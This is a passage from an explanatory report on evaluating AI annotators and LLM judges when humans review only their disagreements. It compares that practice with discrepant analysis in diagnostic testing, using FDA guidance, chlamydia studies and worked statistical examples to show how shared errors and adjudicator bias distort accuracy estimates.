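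Hard items produce correlated errors even between models that have nothing in common. Suppose a fifth of the items are so hard that each of two annotators gets half of them wrong, independently of the other, and neither errs on the rest. Each has an error rate of 10%, but both are wrong on a quarter of the hard items, or 5% of the total. Their error correlation across all items is 0.44. Adding a different model of similar ability would not change this, but adding one that finds the hard items easy would.

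Difficulty does not seem to fully explain why models make the same mistakes. Kohli used human disagreement to measure difficulty and simulated independent judges that found the same items hard. This shared difficulty accounted for only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset. Ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, about twice as many as the nine models' labels. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Neither measure rules out the possibility that some items are hard specifically for AI models.

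Shared instructions and software can also make every annotator fail together, and changing the models doesn't help. In Gun's main study, four models looked for numerical covenant limits in 15,600 annual reports, using the same prompt and the same automatically selected passages. Later readings of the full reports in a sample found 16 limits that were missing from all four models' results. Five were outside the selected passages, and eight were of a kind that the prompt didn't ask for. Two more were formulas, which the software did not count as numbers. All four models found the last one, but a quotation check rejected their answers because a page break split the sentence.

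A team can reduce this kind of error by giving the annotators different instructions or different views of the document, and by rewriting ambiguous rules. Rewording a prompt that all the annotators share is unlikely to be enough. When Kohli reworded the prompt for all nine judges, or reversed the order of the labels, the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli gave every judge the same new prompt in these experiments, so they don't show what would happen if each judge had its own.

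### Why agreement and kappa cannot separate knowledge from error

Many papers report how often their annotators agree, or Cohen's kappa, which adjusts this rate for chance agreement. If p is the observed agreement rate and c is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). Two annotators who each use "yes" half the time and agree on 90% of the items have a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

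Two very different pairs of annotators could produce that result. Both annotators could be 95% accurate and never wrong on the same item, in which case each one's errors account for half of the disagreements. Or both could be 75% accurate, making the same error on 20% of items and each being wrong alone on another 5%. The labels would look identical, and so would any statistic computed from them. Kappa corrects for how often the annotators use each label, but it contains no information about which labels are right.

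Goel and colleagues designed a measure, CAPA, that replaces c with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which a plain correlation of errors does not, and it can account for each model's confidence. In the example, CAPA is −0.05 for the accurate pair and 0.73 for the inaccurate one. However, an analyst needs to know the models' accuracy to compute CAPA, and can't determine it from the agreed labels.

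The annual reports Gun analyzed show the problem in real data. At first, the analysis counted only limits stated in the main text. When Gun also counted the contracts attached to the reports, the models' answers for 310 reports changed from a unanimous "no" to a unanimous "yes", and a check of 100 of these found that the new answer was right for 98. This removed hundreds of shared errors, but the rate of unanimous agreement barely changed, from 89.2% to 88.9%. For every pair of models, Cohen's kappa rose and Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, fell.

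Analysts can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

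### When agreement did predict correctness

Agreement is most reliable when the annotators are accurate. On short factual statements, such as comparisons of numbers, when two of Gorbett and colleagues' models both accepted a claim, it was false less than 3% of the time. Agreement was informative even on Kohli's difficult sentence pairs, where about 9% of the unanimous labels were wrong, compared with 36.9% of the majority labels on the other pairs. This difference is useful for deciding what humans should read first, but independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of the unanimous pairs.

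Ding found that the consistency of a model's answers to the same question predicted correctness at least weakly in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. The strength of this relationship varied a lot between models. When at least 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to a question were the same, that answer was right 80% of the time. The figure was 64% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, whose answers were more consistent.

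The reliability of agreement can also depend on which label the annotators agree on. When all four of Gun's models flagged a covenant limit, the fuller readings confirmed it in 138 of 140 sampled reports. A unanimous "no" was less reliable, as an estimated 5% of those reports did contain a limit. A "yes" has to cite a sentence, which the software can check, but all four models can answer "no" because none received the right page.

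## The same design in medical testing and the dispute over it

Microbiology laboratories were reviewing only the samples on which tests disagreed, a practice called discrepant analysis, long before anyone labelled data with language models. Statisticians began to dispute the practice in the late 1990s, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical tests for sale, advised against it in 2007. The defenders' case was reasonable but relied on a fact about one of the tests that has no obvious equivalent among AI annotators.

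### Why laboratories retested only the disagreements

Laboratories long judged new tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection, against cell culture, in which a technician tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's specimen. Culture almost never finds an infection that isn't there, but it misses some real ones. In the 1990s laboratories began to use tests that copy the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect. These gave positive results on some specimens that had tested negative by culture, and the usual comparison counts every such result as a false positive. As Alonzo and Pepe explain, many of these results came from real infections that culture had missed, so the new tests looked less specific than they were.

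An imperfect reference can badly distort a test's measured accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical case, published by Valenstein in 1990, in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have a sensitivity of 67.1%. Laboratories used discrepant analysis to correct this distortion. They ran a third test on the specimens where the new test and culture disagreed, and changed the culture result if the third test contradicted it. Alonzo and Pepe date the practice to at least 1984 and list studies that used it for gonorrhoea, tuberculosis, hepatitis C, herpes and several other infections.

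The design was also cheap because only specimens on which the two tests disagreed needed a third test. In the chlamydia study of 324 people mentioned earlier, the new test (an immunoassay, which uses antibodies to detect the bacterium) and culture disagreed on only 10 specimens. The new test found 20 of the 23 infections that culture found, a sensitivity of 87.0%. When PCR, a DNA-amplification test, was used to settle the 10 disagreements, the new test's calculated sensitivity rose to 24 of 26, or 92.3%.

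The researchers had also run PCR on the 294 specimens that were negative on both tests and found two infections. Alonzo and Pepe use these results to try out what they call a composite reference standard, which counts a person as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, whatever the new test shows. By that standard, the new test found 24 of 29 infections, or 82.8%. Two of the three extra infections come from specimens that discrepant analysis never retests. The third comes from a specimen that was positive on culture but not on PCR, which the composite standard still counts. This standard requires PCR on all 301 culture-negative specimens, although a laboratory can save work by retesting a random sample of them.

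### What the critics and the defenders showed

Hadgu published the first criticism of discrepant analysis in 1996, according to Alonzo and Pepe. Over the next two years, Hadgu, Miller, and Lipman and Astles showed with algebra and numerical examples that the method overstates sensitivity and specificity even when the third test is always right, because errors that the new test shares with culture stay in the reference.

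Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, defended the method but acknowledged its bias, which they compared with the bias from using culture alone. For specificity, they found that the method's bias was small and usually less than with culture alone. For sensitivity, they found that the comparison depends critically on culture's own specificity. In the version they analysed, laboratories retest only specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture, where a more sensitive test is likely to have found something that culture missed.

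A made-up example shows how both findings arise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have chlamydia. The new test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, culture has a sensitivity of 70%, and the two are conditionally independent. A third test, which is always right, determines the final result for specimens that were positive only on the new test. The table gives the figures a laboratory would report for the new test.

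| Culture's specificity | Sensitivity, culture alone | Sensitivity, after retesting | Specificity, culture alone | Specificity, after retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| 99% | 79.9% | 85.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| 98% | 71.8% | 78.4% | 96.1% | 99.0% |

Culture misses 30 of the 100 infections, and the new test finds 27 of those. With culture alone as the reference, these 27 count as false positives and lower the specificity to 96.1%. The third test confirms all 27, which brings the specificity back to almost exactly its true value. This happens in every row.

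The effect on estimated sensitivity is different, and it depends on culture's specificity. If culture never gives a false positive, comparing the new test with culture alone gives the correct sensitivity of 90%. Retesting raises the estimate to 92.8%, because it adds the 27 infections that only the new test found but not the 3 that both tests missed. If culture's specificity is 98%, culture wrongly reports 18 infections among the 900 healthy patients. The new test correctly clears nearly all of them, but the comparison counts each correct result as a missed infection. Nobody retests those specimens, so the estimate rises only from 71.8% to 78.4%, which is nearly 12 points too low. A laboratory that also retested the specimens on which only culture was positive would get 92.8% in every row, which is still too high.

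Hawkins and colleagues divide culture errors into four groups, because culture can miss an infection or report a false one, and the new test can be positive or negative in either case. All four groups affect the measured sensitivity, but retesting only the specimens that were positive on the new test and negative on culture uncovers just one of them.

Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the claim that the bias in specificity is small. (The article appeared in a December 1999 journal issue, although a government archive dates it 2001.) Using a published example, Hadgu argued that both sensitivity and specificity can be overestimated by a clinically important margin. Hadgu also argued that discrepant analysis is unscientific because the results of a test under evaluation should not help determine who counts as ill.

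That objection would hold even if the bias were small. Two laboratories could test the same patients with the same culture and the same third test, and still count different people as infected because they were evaluating different new tests. Their sensitivity figures would not be comparable. Similarly, when a team replaces one AI annotator with another, the disagreements change, so the adjudicator sees different items and some of the reference labels change.

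The objection is weaker for a model that took no part in the labelling. Its answers had no effect on the reference labels, so the finished dataset is an ordinary imperfect reference for it, much as culture was. Its score could be too low, because it is marked wrong where it is right and the annotators share an error, or too high, because it is marked right where it makes the same mistake they did.

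The critics were right about the arithmetic, and Green and colleagues did not dispute that a bias exists. Their defence shows that an estimate with an upward bias can still be better than one based on a poor reference. A laboratory can rely on this only if it knows how the reference errs. Laboratories testing for chlamydia had some idea, because experts generally accepted that culture's specificity was close to 100%. AI teams seldom know anything comparable about an annotator. The closest case is Gun's study of debt covenants, where a "yes" was easier to check than a "no".

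By 2002 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had also become wary of discrepant analysis. Its guidelines, *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (2002), acknowledge that most evaluators of these tests had used the method and that statisticians and epidemiologists strongly contested it. The guidelines say it biases sensitivity estimates upwards and leaves specificity estimates ambiguous. They also report that package inserts for newly cleared gonorrhoea tests now included studies with independent reference tests and no discrepant analysis.

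Comparisons with an independent reference supported the laboratories' original suspicion that culture was missing infections. In one chlamydia study that CDC cites, PCR served as the reference for three other methods. In cervical specimens, a second DNA-amplification test found 85.5% of the infections, culture found 74.7%, and a genetic test without amplification found 61.9%. (Two amplification tests may share errors, which would favour the new test over culture.)

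### The FDA's example of 220 people

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) followed a joint meeting of four expert panels in 1998 and a public draft in 2003. It includes an invented example in which 220 people take a new test and an older one. The reader knows the true condition of all 220, but a laboratory that retested only the people on whom the two tests disagreed would not.

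| New test | Old test | People | Ill | Not ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |
| Total | | 220 | 51 | 169 |

The two tests agree on 211 people and are both wrong on seven of them, missing six who are ill and flagging one who is not. A perfect third test then settles the nine cases where they disagree, and shows that the new test was right on eight and the old test on one. The next table compares three ways of scoring the new test.

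| Measure for the new test | True | Agreement with the old test | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44/51 = 86.3% | 40/44 = 90.9% | 45/46 = 97.8% |
| Specificity | 168/169 = 99.4% | 171/176 = 97.2% | 174/174 = 100% |
| Accuracy | 212/220 = 96.4% | 211/220 = 95.9% | 219/220 = 99.5% |

The FDA does not print the resolved sensitivity, because it considers any such figure invalid, but readers can calculate it from the revised table. The revised reference counts 46 people as ill: the 40 whom both tests flagged and the six whom the third test confirmed. The new test flagged 45 of these. Its apparent sensitivity is 11.5 points too high, almost entirely because the calculation leaves out the six ill people whom both tests missed. Before the retest, it was less than 5 points too high.

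Accuracy follows the same pattern. The resolved figure exceeds true accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, which is the seven shared errors divided by 220. The plain agreement rate, which involves no retesting, differs from true accuracy by only half a point.

The results for the nine retested people also exaggerate the relative difference between the two tests' error rates. The new test is wrong on eight of the 220 people, but it shares seven of those errors with the old test, so the retest exposes only one. The old test is wrong on 15 people, and the retest exposes eight of those errors. Anyone who looked only at the nine would think that the old test made eight times as many errors as the new one, when it actually makes fewer than twice as many. According to the guidance, a reliable retest shows which test is right more often, but not the relative size of the difference.

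Agreement with the old test can also misstate sensitivity. In a second version of the example, the FDA raises the number of healthy people from 169 to 676, which lowers the prevalence from 23% to 7%. Both tests perform as before, but the share of the old test's positives that the new test also flags falls from 90.9% to 76.8%. Resolving the disagreements in this larger group would give a sensitivity estimate of 48 of 49, or 98.0%. The true sensitivity is still 86.3%, so the agreement figure is now more than 9 points too low and the estimate after resolution is almost 12 points too high.

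The guidance adds that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. Resolution can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Settling the nine disagreements with a fair coin would resolve four or five in the new test's favor on average and raise the agreement rate from 95.9% to about 98%. A higher score after adjudication is therefore no evidence that the adjudicator was right or that the annotators are good.

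### What the FDA recommends

The FDA calls discrepant analysis "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. It knows of no scientifically valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even when the third test is a reference standard. For an unbiased estimate it sets two conditions:

- The third test must be a reference standard.
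- The third test must also cover at least some of the people on whom the first two tests agreed.

In AI labelling, these conditions require an adjudicator whose labels are reliable enough to treat as the truth and an audit of a sample of the items on which the annotators agree. A pipeline that sends humans only the disagreements fails the second condition, however good the adjudicator is. The FDA's recommended designs sample the agreements at random, because a laboratory that picked them by hand could introduce a new bias.

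If a laboratory has no reference standard and cannot construct one, the FDA recommends that it publish the original table of results and avoid the words "sensitivity" and "specificity". The laboratory should report positive percent agreement, the share of the old test's positives that the new test also marks positive, and negative percent agreement, the corresponding share for negatives. It may list the results of any retests separately but should not use them to revise the table.

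The guidance is not legally binding and is written for companies that want to sell a test in the United States. It does not cover academic laboratories, which may partly explain why resolved figures continued to appear.

### How laboratories report disagreements now

*Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* (2010), an example from three years after the guidance, used another laboratory method to settle the disagreements about a PCR test. This raised the test's measured specificity from 88.6% to 93.6% and the share of its positive results that counted as correct from 71.0% to 84.3%.

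Three studies from 2026 retested disagreements but used the results differently. Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, compared a new test for 22 respiratory infections with an established one on 1,482 specimens. An independent laboratory, without knowing the earlier results, ran a third test on the specimens where the two disagreed. Tai and colleagues report the third test's results but do not use them to reclassify anything, and they keep the established test as the reference for their main analysis. They explain that a test run only on disagreements cannot serve as a reference standard or show which of the other two tests was wrong. Their approach follows the FDA's advice closely, but their figures measure agreement with the established test, not how often both tests are wrong.

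Pryce, Haygarth and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, compared the RespiV test with an established panel on 2,000 specimens. For four viruses, they ran a third test on the specimens on which the first two disagreed and took the majority result as the consensus. They report the original agreement first, then agreement with the consensus. RespiV's positive agreement rose from 92.0% to 98.6% for influenza A and from 88.3% to 94.0% for the virus that causes COVID-19.

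This kind of majority vote is the same as discrepant analysis. When the first two tests agree, they already form a majority, so a third test could not change the result and the laboratory has no reason to run it. The same applies to an AI pipeline that calls in a third model or a human only to break ties. Its labels may be described as a majority of three, but the first two annotators alone decide the label whenever they agree.

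Both tests help to form the consensus, so both can score well against it. The established panel reached 100% positive agreement for influenza A (70 of 70). But Pryce and colleagues sequenced 14 specimens that had tested positive only on RespiV, and were therefore negative by consensus, and found influenza A genetic material in all 14. The amounts were close to the limit of detection, and only one specimen tested positive again, so it is debatable whether the consensus missed real infections.

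Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, also give figures from before and after investigating disagreements. They tested spinal fluid for up to 16 causes of meningitis and encephalitis. The new panel detected 222 of the 260 infections that the comparison methods reported, a positive agreement of 85.4%. After the team investigated 62 disagreements, 34 of which remained unresolved, positive agreement rose to 95.3%.

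Some of that rise probably corrects errors in the comparison method, since further tests often failed to confirm infections it had reported. But the two methods also agreed on 25,712 negative results, counting each pathogen separately, and the resolution testing covered none of them. If one in a thousand of these were wrong, the new panel would have missed about 26 more infections, and its sensitivity would fall back to about 86%.

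## What the reviewed disagreements can establish

If we assume for now that the human reviewer is always right, reviewing only the disagreements is enough to measure exactly how much more accurate one AI annotator is than the other, but not how accurate either one is.

### The difference in accuracy

An annotator wins a disagreement if it is right and the other annotator is wrong. A's accuracy is r + a and B's is r + b, so the difference between them is a − b:

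A's accuracy − B's accuracy = (disagreements A won − disagreements B won) / all items

Items on which two annotators agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy, because the annotators are either both right or both wrong. If there are three or more labels, the same is true of disagreements on which both are wrong.

In the *Peerify* data on 800 review claims, adjudicators sided with GPT-5-mini in 158 disagreements and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 136. GPT-5-mini was therefore more accurate on those claims by 22/800, or 2.75 points, no matter how many of the 480 agreed labels were wrong. Resolved estimates preserve this difference because they count shared errors as correct, which raises both models' estimated accuracy by the same amount. So Gemini's 6-point lead over GPT-5 Mini in Atasoy and colleagues' revised figures is correct if the adjudicators were right, even if both figures are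 too high.

McNemar's test checks whether such a lead could easily be due to chance. If two annotators are equally accurate in the long run, each is equally likely to win any disagreement that one of them wins. The test statistic is

(A's wins − B's wins)² / (A's wins + B's wins)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For *Peerify* it is 22²/294, or about 1.6, so the data don't show that GPT-5-mini would also be more accurate on new claims. The approximate 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from −1.4 to 6.9 points.

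With few disagreements, it is better to calculate the probability directly, as for coin flips. In the FDA's example of 220 people, the new test was right in eight disagreements and the old test in one. Nine flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* compares SAFE-AI with a language model on its own, using records of delayed care, and SAFE-AI was right in all 34 disagreements. SAFE-AI and a second comparison system never disagreed, so the test had no data to use.

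### What the FDA's remark covers

The FDA writes that resolving disagreements can show which test is right more often, but that "you cannot quantify how much more". This seems too strong for the difference in accuracy. In the example, the new test is more accurate by (8 − 1)/220, or 3.2 percentage points. The full data give the same difference, with the new test correct for 212 people and the old one for 205.

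The remark does hold for ratios, such as the old test's errors divided by the new test's. That ratio could range from 8, if none of the 211 agreements are wrong, to about 1.03, if all of them are.

It also holds for other populations, as the guidance's appendix explains. The FDA's second version of the example has four times as many healthy people. Both tests have the same sensitivity and specificity as in the first version, but the new test's lead in accuracy falls to 16/727, or 2.2 percentage points.

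### Sensitivity, specificity and F1

Reviewing the disagreements shows which annotator has higher sensitivity, but not by how much. The difference in sensitivity is the number of positive items that only A found minus the number that only B found, all divided by the total number of items that are actually positive. The review provides the numerator, but the denominator also includes positive items among the unreviewed agreements.

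In the FDA's example, five ill people tested positive only on the new test and one only on the old test, so the new test has the higher sensitivity. The difference in sensitivity would be 4/6, or 67 percentage points, if none of the other 211 people were ill, and 4/217, or less than 2 points, if all of them were. The true difference is 4/51, or 7.8 points. The same reasoning applies to specificity, with the number of people who are not ill in the denominator.

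An analyst who knows the prevalence can calculate the annotators' differences in sensitivity and specificity exactly. If the prevalence is unknown, it can be unclear which annotator is better on a measure that combines the two, such as balanced accuracy, which is their average. When one annotator finds more positives but also raises more false alarms, which of them has the higher balanced accuracy can depend on the prevalence.

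F1 is even harder to establish from the reviewed disagreements. It combines precision and sensitivity, and equals twice the number of positive items an annotator flags, divided by the sum of all positive items and all items it flags. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items, four of them positive. Two classifiers both flag three items and both clear four. The first flags the remaining three, of which only one is positive, and the second clears them, so the second is 10 percentage points more accurate.

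Three positives must then lie among the seven agreements. If they are the three items that both classifiers flagged, the second also has the higher F1, at 0.86 against 0.80. If they are among the four that both cleared, the first wins by 0.20 to 0. The reviewed labels and the prevalence are identical in the two cases. (When two classifiers flag the same number of items, this reversal cannot happen.)

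Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also examined 3,200 pairs of trained classifiers on sets of 500 items. After humans had labelled every disagreement, either classifier could still have been ahead by at least 0.01 in F1 in about 21% of pairs. Knowing the exact number of positives would cut this to about 11%. Both figures count possible reversals rather than observed errors.

Items on which the models agree also matter when a measure takes confidence into account. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) studied a measure that penalises an error more heavily when the model was more confident about that item than about others. Two models can give the same wrong label with different confidence, so their shared error no longer cancels out when they are compared. Across 108 comparisons, labels for the disagreements were always enough to identify the most accurate model but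 never enough to identify the best model on this measure.

*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) points out another exception, the error rate in the worst-served group. Suppose A is better on English messages and B on Spanish ones. Which annotator has the lower error rate in its worse language can then depend on which language is harder for both, and that depends partly on the errors they share.

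### Reviewing the items that both annotators flag

A team can learn much more if humans also review the items that both annotators mark positive. Medical researchers use this design for screening, where they verify everyone who tests positive on either test and nobody who tests negative on both. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, show that it gives unbiased estimates of two ratios:

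- The relative true-positive rate, or relative sensitivity, is A's sensitivity divided by B's.
- The relative false-positive rate is the share of true negatives that A wrongly flags, divided by the same share for B.

Both sensitivities have the unknown number of truly positive items as their denominator, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. The relative sensitivity is then the number of truly positive items A found divided by the number B found. In the FDA's example, a laboratory would have to verify 49 people instead of nine. It would learn that the new test found 44 ill people and the old one 40, a relative sensitivity of 1.10. The new test wrongly flagged one healthy person and the old one four, a relative false-positive rate of 0.25. Neither ratio depends on the six ill people both tests missed.

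The same reasoning applies to the chlamydia study of 324 people described earlier. Culture rarely gives a false positive, so the 20 people who were positive on both tests were almost certainly infected. If PCR was right about the 10 disagreements, the new test found 24 infections and culture found 22, a relative sensitivity of 1.09. Any infections that both tests missed would lower both sensitivities but not change their ratio.

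Pepe compares this design to a case-control study, which can show, for example, how many times more common a disease is among smokers than non-smokers, but not how common it is. *Comparison of the accuracy of two tests with a confirmatory procedure* (1997) treats each person as a matched pair of test results, so standard methods for matched data apply. McNemar's test, for example, can compare sensitivities if it uses only the disagreements that turn out to be truly positive. In the FDA's example, the new test was right on five of these and wrong on one. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the new test would also be more sensitive among new patients.

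If one annotator finds more positives but also raises more false alarms, Chock and colleagues suggest reporting the number of extra false positives per extra true positive. Suppose one annotator finds 10 more harmful messages than another in a set of 10,000, of which 200 are harmful, and raises 98 more false alarms. The ratio is about 10 extra false alarms for each extra harmful message found. If only 100 messages were harmful and both annotators' detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, the ratio would be about 20. Items that both annotators flag cancel out, so the disagreements alone are enough to calculate the ratio.

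Researchers can estimate the relative sensitivity of two tests even when each person takes only one of them, provided the two groups have the same prevalence. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) describes a cervical screening trial where equal prevalence was doubtful because more women withdrew when the first test required a clinician to take the sample. This problem does not arise when two annotators label the same items.

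### How wide the range is when nobody checks an agreement

Without any assumption about the agreements, A's accuracy can range from a, if every agreed label is wrong, to 1 − b, if every one is right. In the example of 10,000 messages, A was right in 118 disagreements and wrong in 118, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 1.18% to 98.82%. The width of this range is the agreement rate, so a team whose judges agree more often has fewer disagreements to review and knows less about the judges' accuracy.

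The same method works for other measures. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes it for medical tests. An analyst tries every possible number of ill people among the unverified patients and calculates the sensitivity and specificity that would result from each. The table shows this method applied to judge A.

| Measure for A | Disagreements reviewed (236 messages) | Both-flagged messages reviewed too (454) | True |
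|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.2% to 98.8% | 2.4% to 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Sensitivity | 0.2% to 92.2% | 1.4% to 87.5% | 70.0% |
| Specificity | 23.7% to 99.0% | 33.3% to 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Precision | 6.0% to 70.8% | 41.7% | 41.7% |

The upper ends of the ranges in the first column are the resolved estimates, which treat every agreement as correct and so are the most favourable figures that the reviewed labels allow. If humans also review the 218 messages that both judges flagged, they will have seen everything A flagged, and A's precision will be known exactly. The range for sensitivity will barely narrow, because it depends on the 9,546 messages that neither judge flagged.

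Verified-only estimates can be impossible. Alonzo describes 487 emergency patients who had a heart scan, only 78 of whom had the definitive test for coronary disease. The estimates from those 78 are 74% sensitivity and 65% specificity, but no combination of diagnoses for the other 409 could produce both figures for all 487. The same is true of A's verified-only sensitivity and specificity, both 50%.

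Disagreements rule out some possibilities even before an adjudicator reviews them. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, notes that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, while complete agreement rules out nothing. A project can use this as an alarm for AI judges. If it requires both judges to be at least 95% accurate, a disagreement rate above 10% proves that at least one falls short, but no disagreement rate can prove that both meet the requirement.

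### Assumptions that narrow the range

The simplest assumption is that the agreed labels have some minimum accuracy. If at least 95% of them are right, A's accuracy lies between 93.9% and 98.8%. To narrow that range to one percentage point, a team has to assume that at least about 99% are right, which is close to assuming the accuracy it wants to measure.

A limit on prevalence can help more. Suppose humans have reviewed everything that either judge flagged and found 160 harmful messages, and the team is confident that no more than 3% of all messages are harmful. At most 140 more harmful messages can then be among those that neither judge flagged. A's accuracy must lie between 96.4% and 97.8%, and its sensitivity between 46.7% and 87.5%. The limit must come from a source other than the two judges' labels, because an estimate based on those labels would leave out the harmful messages that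 both judges missed.

*Confidence bounds for the sensitivity lack of a less specific diagnostic test* (2010) uses a similar limit to compare tests without a reference standard. Assuming that at most 15% of 256 specimens were positive, it finds that one culture method was at least 2 percentage points more sensitive than a direct test. For another method, the lower bound was −4 percentage points, so the data could not show an improvement.

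An analyst can also assume that one annotator's accuracy is already known. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) does this to evaluate an update to a model that detects an irregular heartbeat in recordings from implanted monitors. The old model's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence came from an earlier study, and experts labelled only the 307 of 4,302 recordings on which the two models disagreed. Adding the 14.8-point difference calculated from the disagreements to the old model's specificity of 72.7% gives the new model a specificity of 87.5%.

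Experts then labelled all 1,372 recordings in a second dataset. The new model's specificity there was 88.9%, close to the estimate, but the old model's was 81.4% rather than the assumed 72.7%, so the new model's lead was only 7.5 points. Had Musgrove and colleagues started from 81.4%, their estimate for the new model would have been about 96%. They warn that a model's performance can drift over time, but they don't simulate the effect of assuming the wrong sensitivity or specificity for the old model, as they do for prevalence.

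If the reference's accuracy is unknown, an analyst can try several values. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) does this for a medical test and finds that assuming a less sensitive reference lowers the bottom of the range for the new test's sensitivity without raising the top. The usual estimate was too high under every value tried.

### Scoring a third judge on the disagreements

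The disagreements between A and B are a fair basis for comparing A with B, but not for comparing either with a third judge, C, that played no part in selecting them. C can differ from A on items where A and B agree. No human reviews those items, so the errors on them no longer cancel in a comparison of A with C.

Suppose all three judges are 90% accurate on both harmful and benign messages, and their errors are conditionally independent. On the items where A and B disagree, those two must average 50% while C scores 90%, so C looks far better even though all three are equally accurate overall. VerifyBench-Hard has the same problem, because its selection rule limits the average score of the five models used to select its items but not the scores of other models.

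Comparing two outside judges on only the disagreements can also give the wrong ranking. Suppose A and B disagree on 100 of 1,000 items. Judge C is right on 60 of these and on 98% of the other 900, while judge D is right on 70 and on 95%. D is more accurate on the disagreements, but C is more accurate overall, at 94.2% against 92.5%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found such changes in real rankings. They used one model at a time to remove easy items from four language datasets, then scored 18 models on the rest. The ranking depended on which model was used to filter the items, and models built on the same base as that model did especially badly. Human annotators also disagreed disproportionately often on the remaining items. Keeping only items on which two models differ is a different kind of filter,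 but the scores still depend on which models are used to select the items. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) goes further, calling absolute scores meaningless as measures of ability on test sets built from one system's failures.

To compare C fairly with A and B on accuracy, humans also need to label the items where C disagrees with the label A and B share. Each new judge therefore adds items to review, and these are missing from a benchmark that keeps only the original disagreements. Labels for every item on which at least two candidates differed were enough to settle all 108 of Kuboyama's accuracy comparisons.

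## When the human adjudicator is wrong or influenced

If the adjudicator makes mistakes, even the difference in accuracy between two annotators becomes uncertain. Suppose A and B label 1,000 items yes or no and disagree on 240. A is right on 150 of these and B on 90, so A is more accurate by 6 points. Four different adjudicators would produce these results:

| Adjudicator | A's wins | B's wins | Measured lead for A |
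|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 150 | 90 | 6.0 points |
| Wrong on a random 20% of disagreements | 138 | 102 | 3.6 points |
| Sides with A on 20% of the items where A is wrong | 168 | 72 | 9.6 points |
| Sides with B on 20% of the items where B is wrong | 120 | 120 | 0 points |

Each mistake moves the gap by two items, because it takes a win from one annotator and gives it to the other. If the adjudicator sides with A on a share u of the disagreements where A is wrong, and with B on a share v of those where B is wrong, then

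measured gap = (a − b) + 2ub − 2va

where a and b are again the shares of all items on which only A or only B is right. If u and v both equal e, this becomes (a − b) × (1 − 2e). Random errors therefore tend to shrink a lead, but errors that favour one annotator can erase a lead or create one. In the earlier example of harmful messages, the two judges are equally accurate and each wins 118 disagreements. An adjudicator who wrongly sides with A on 24 of them would report 142 wins to 94. McNemar's statistic would be 9.8, far above the significance threshold, and the team would conclude that A is better.

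The totals don't reveal such mistakes because, with two possible labels, the two judges' resolved accuracies average to the agreement rate plus half the disagreement rate, whatever the adjudicator decides. The FDA's condition that the third test be a reference standard would rule these errors out, but human labellers are often not accurate enough to serve as one.

### Human error on difficult items

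Items that divide the models are often hard for people too, so a human's overall error rate can understate their error rate on disagreements. In the earlier case, a fifth of the items are hard and the models never err on the rest, so every disagreement is on a hard item. A human who is wrong on 20% of hard items and 1% of easy ones is wrong on 4.8% of all items but 20% of the disagreements.

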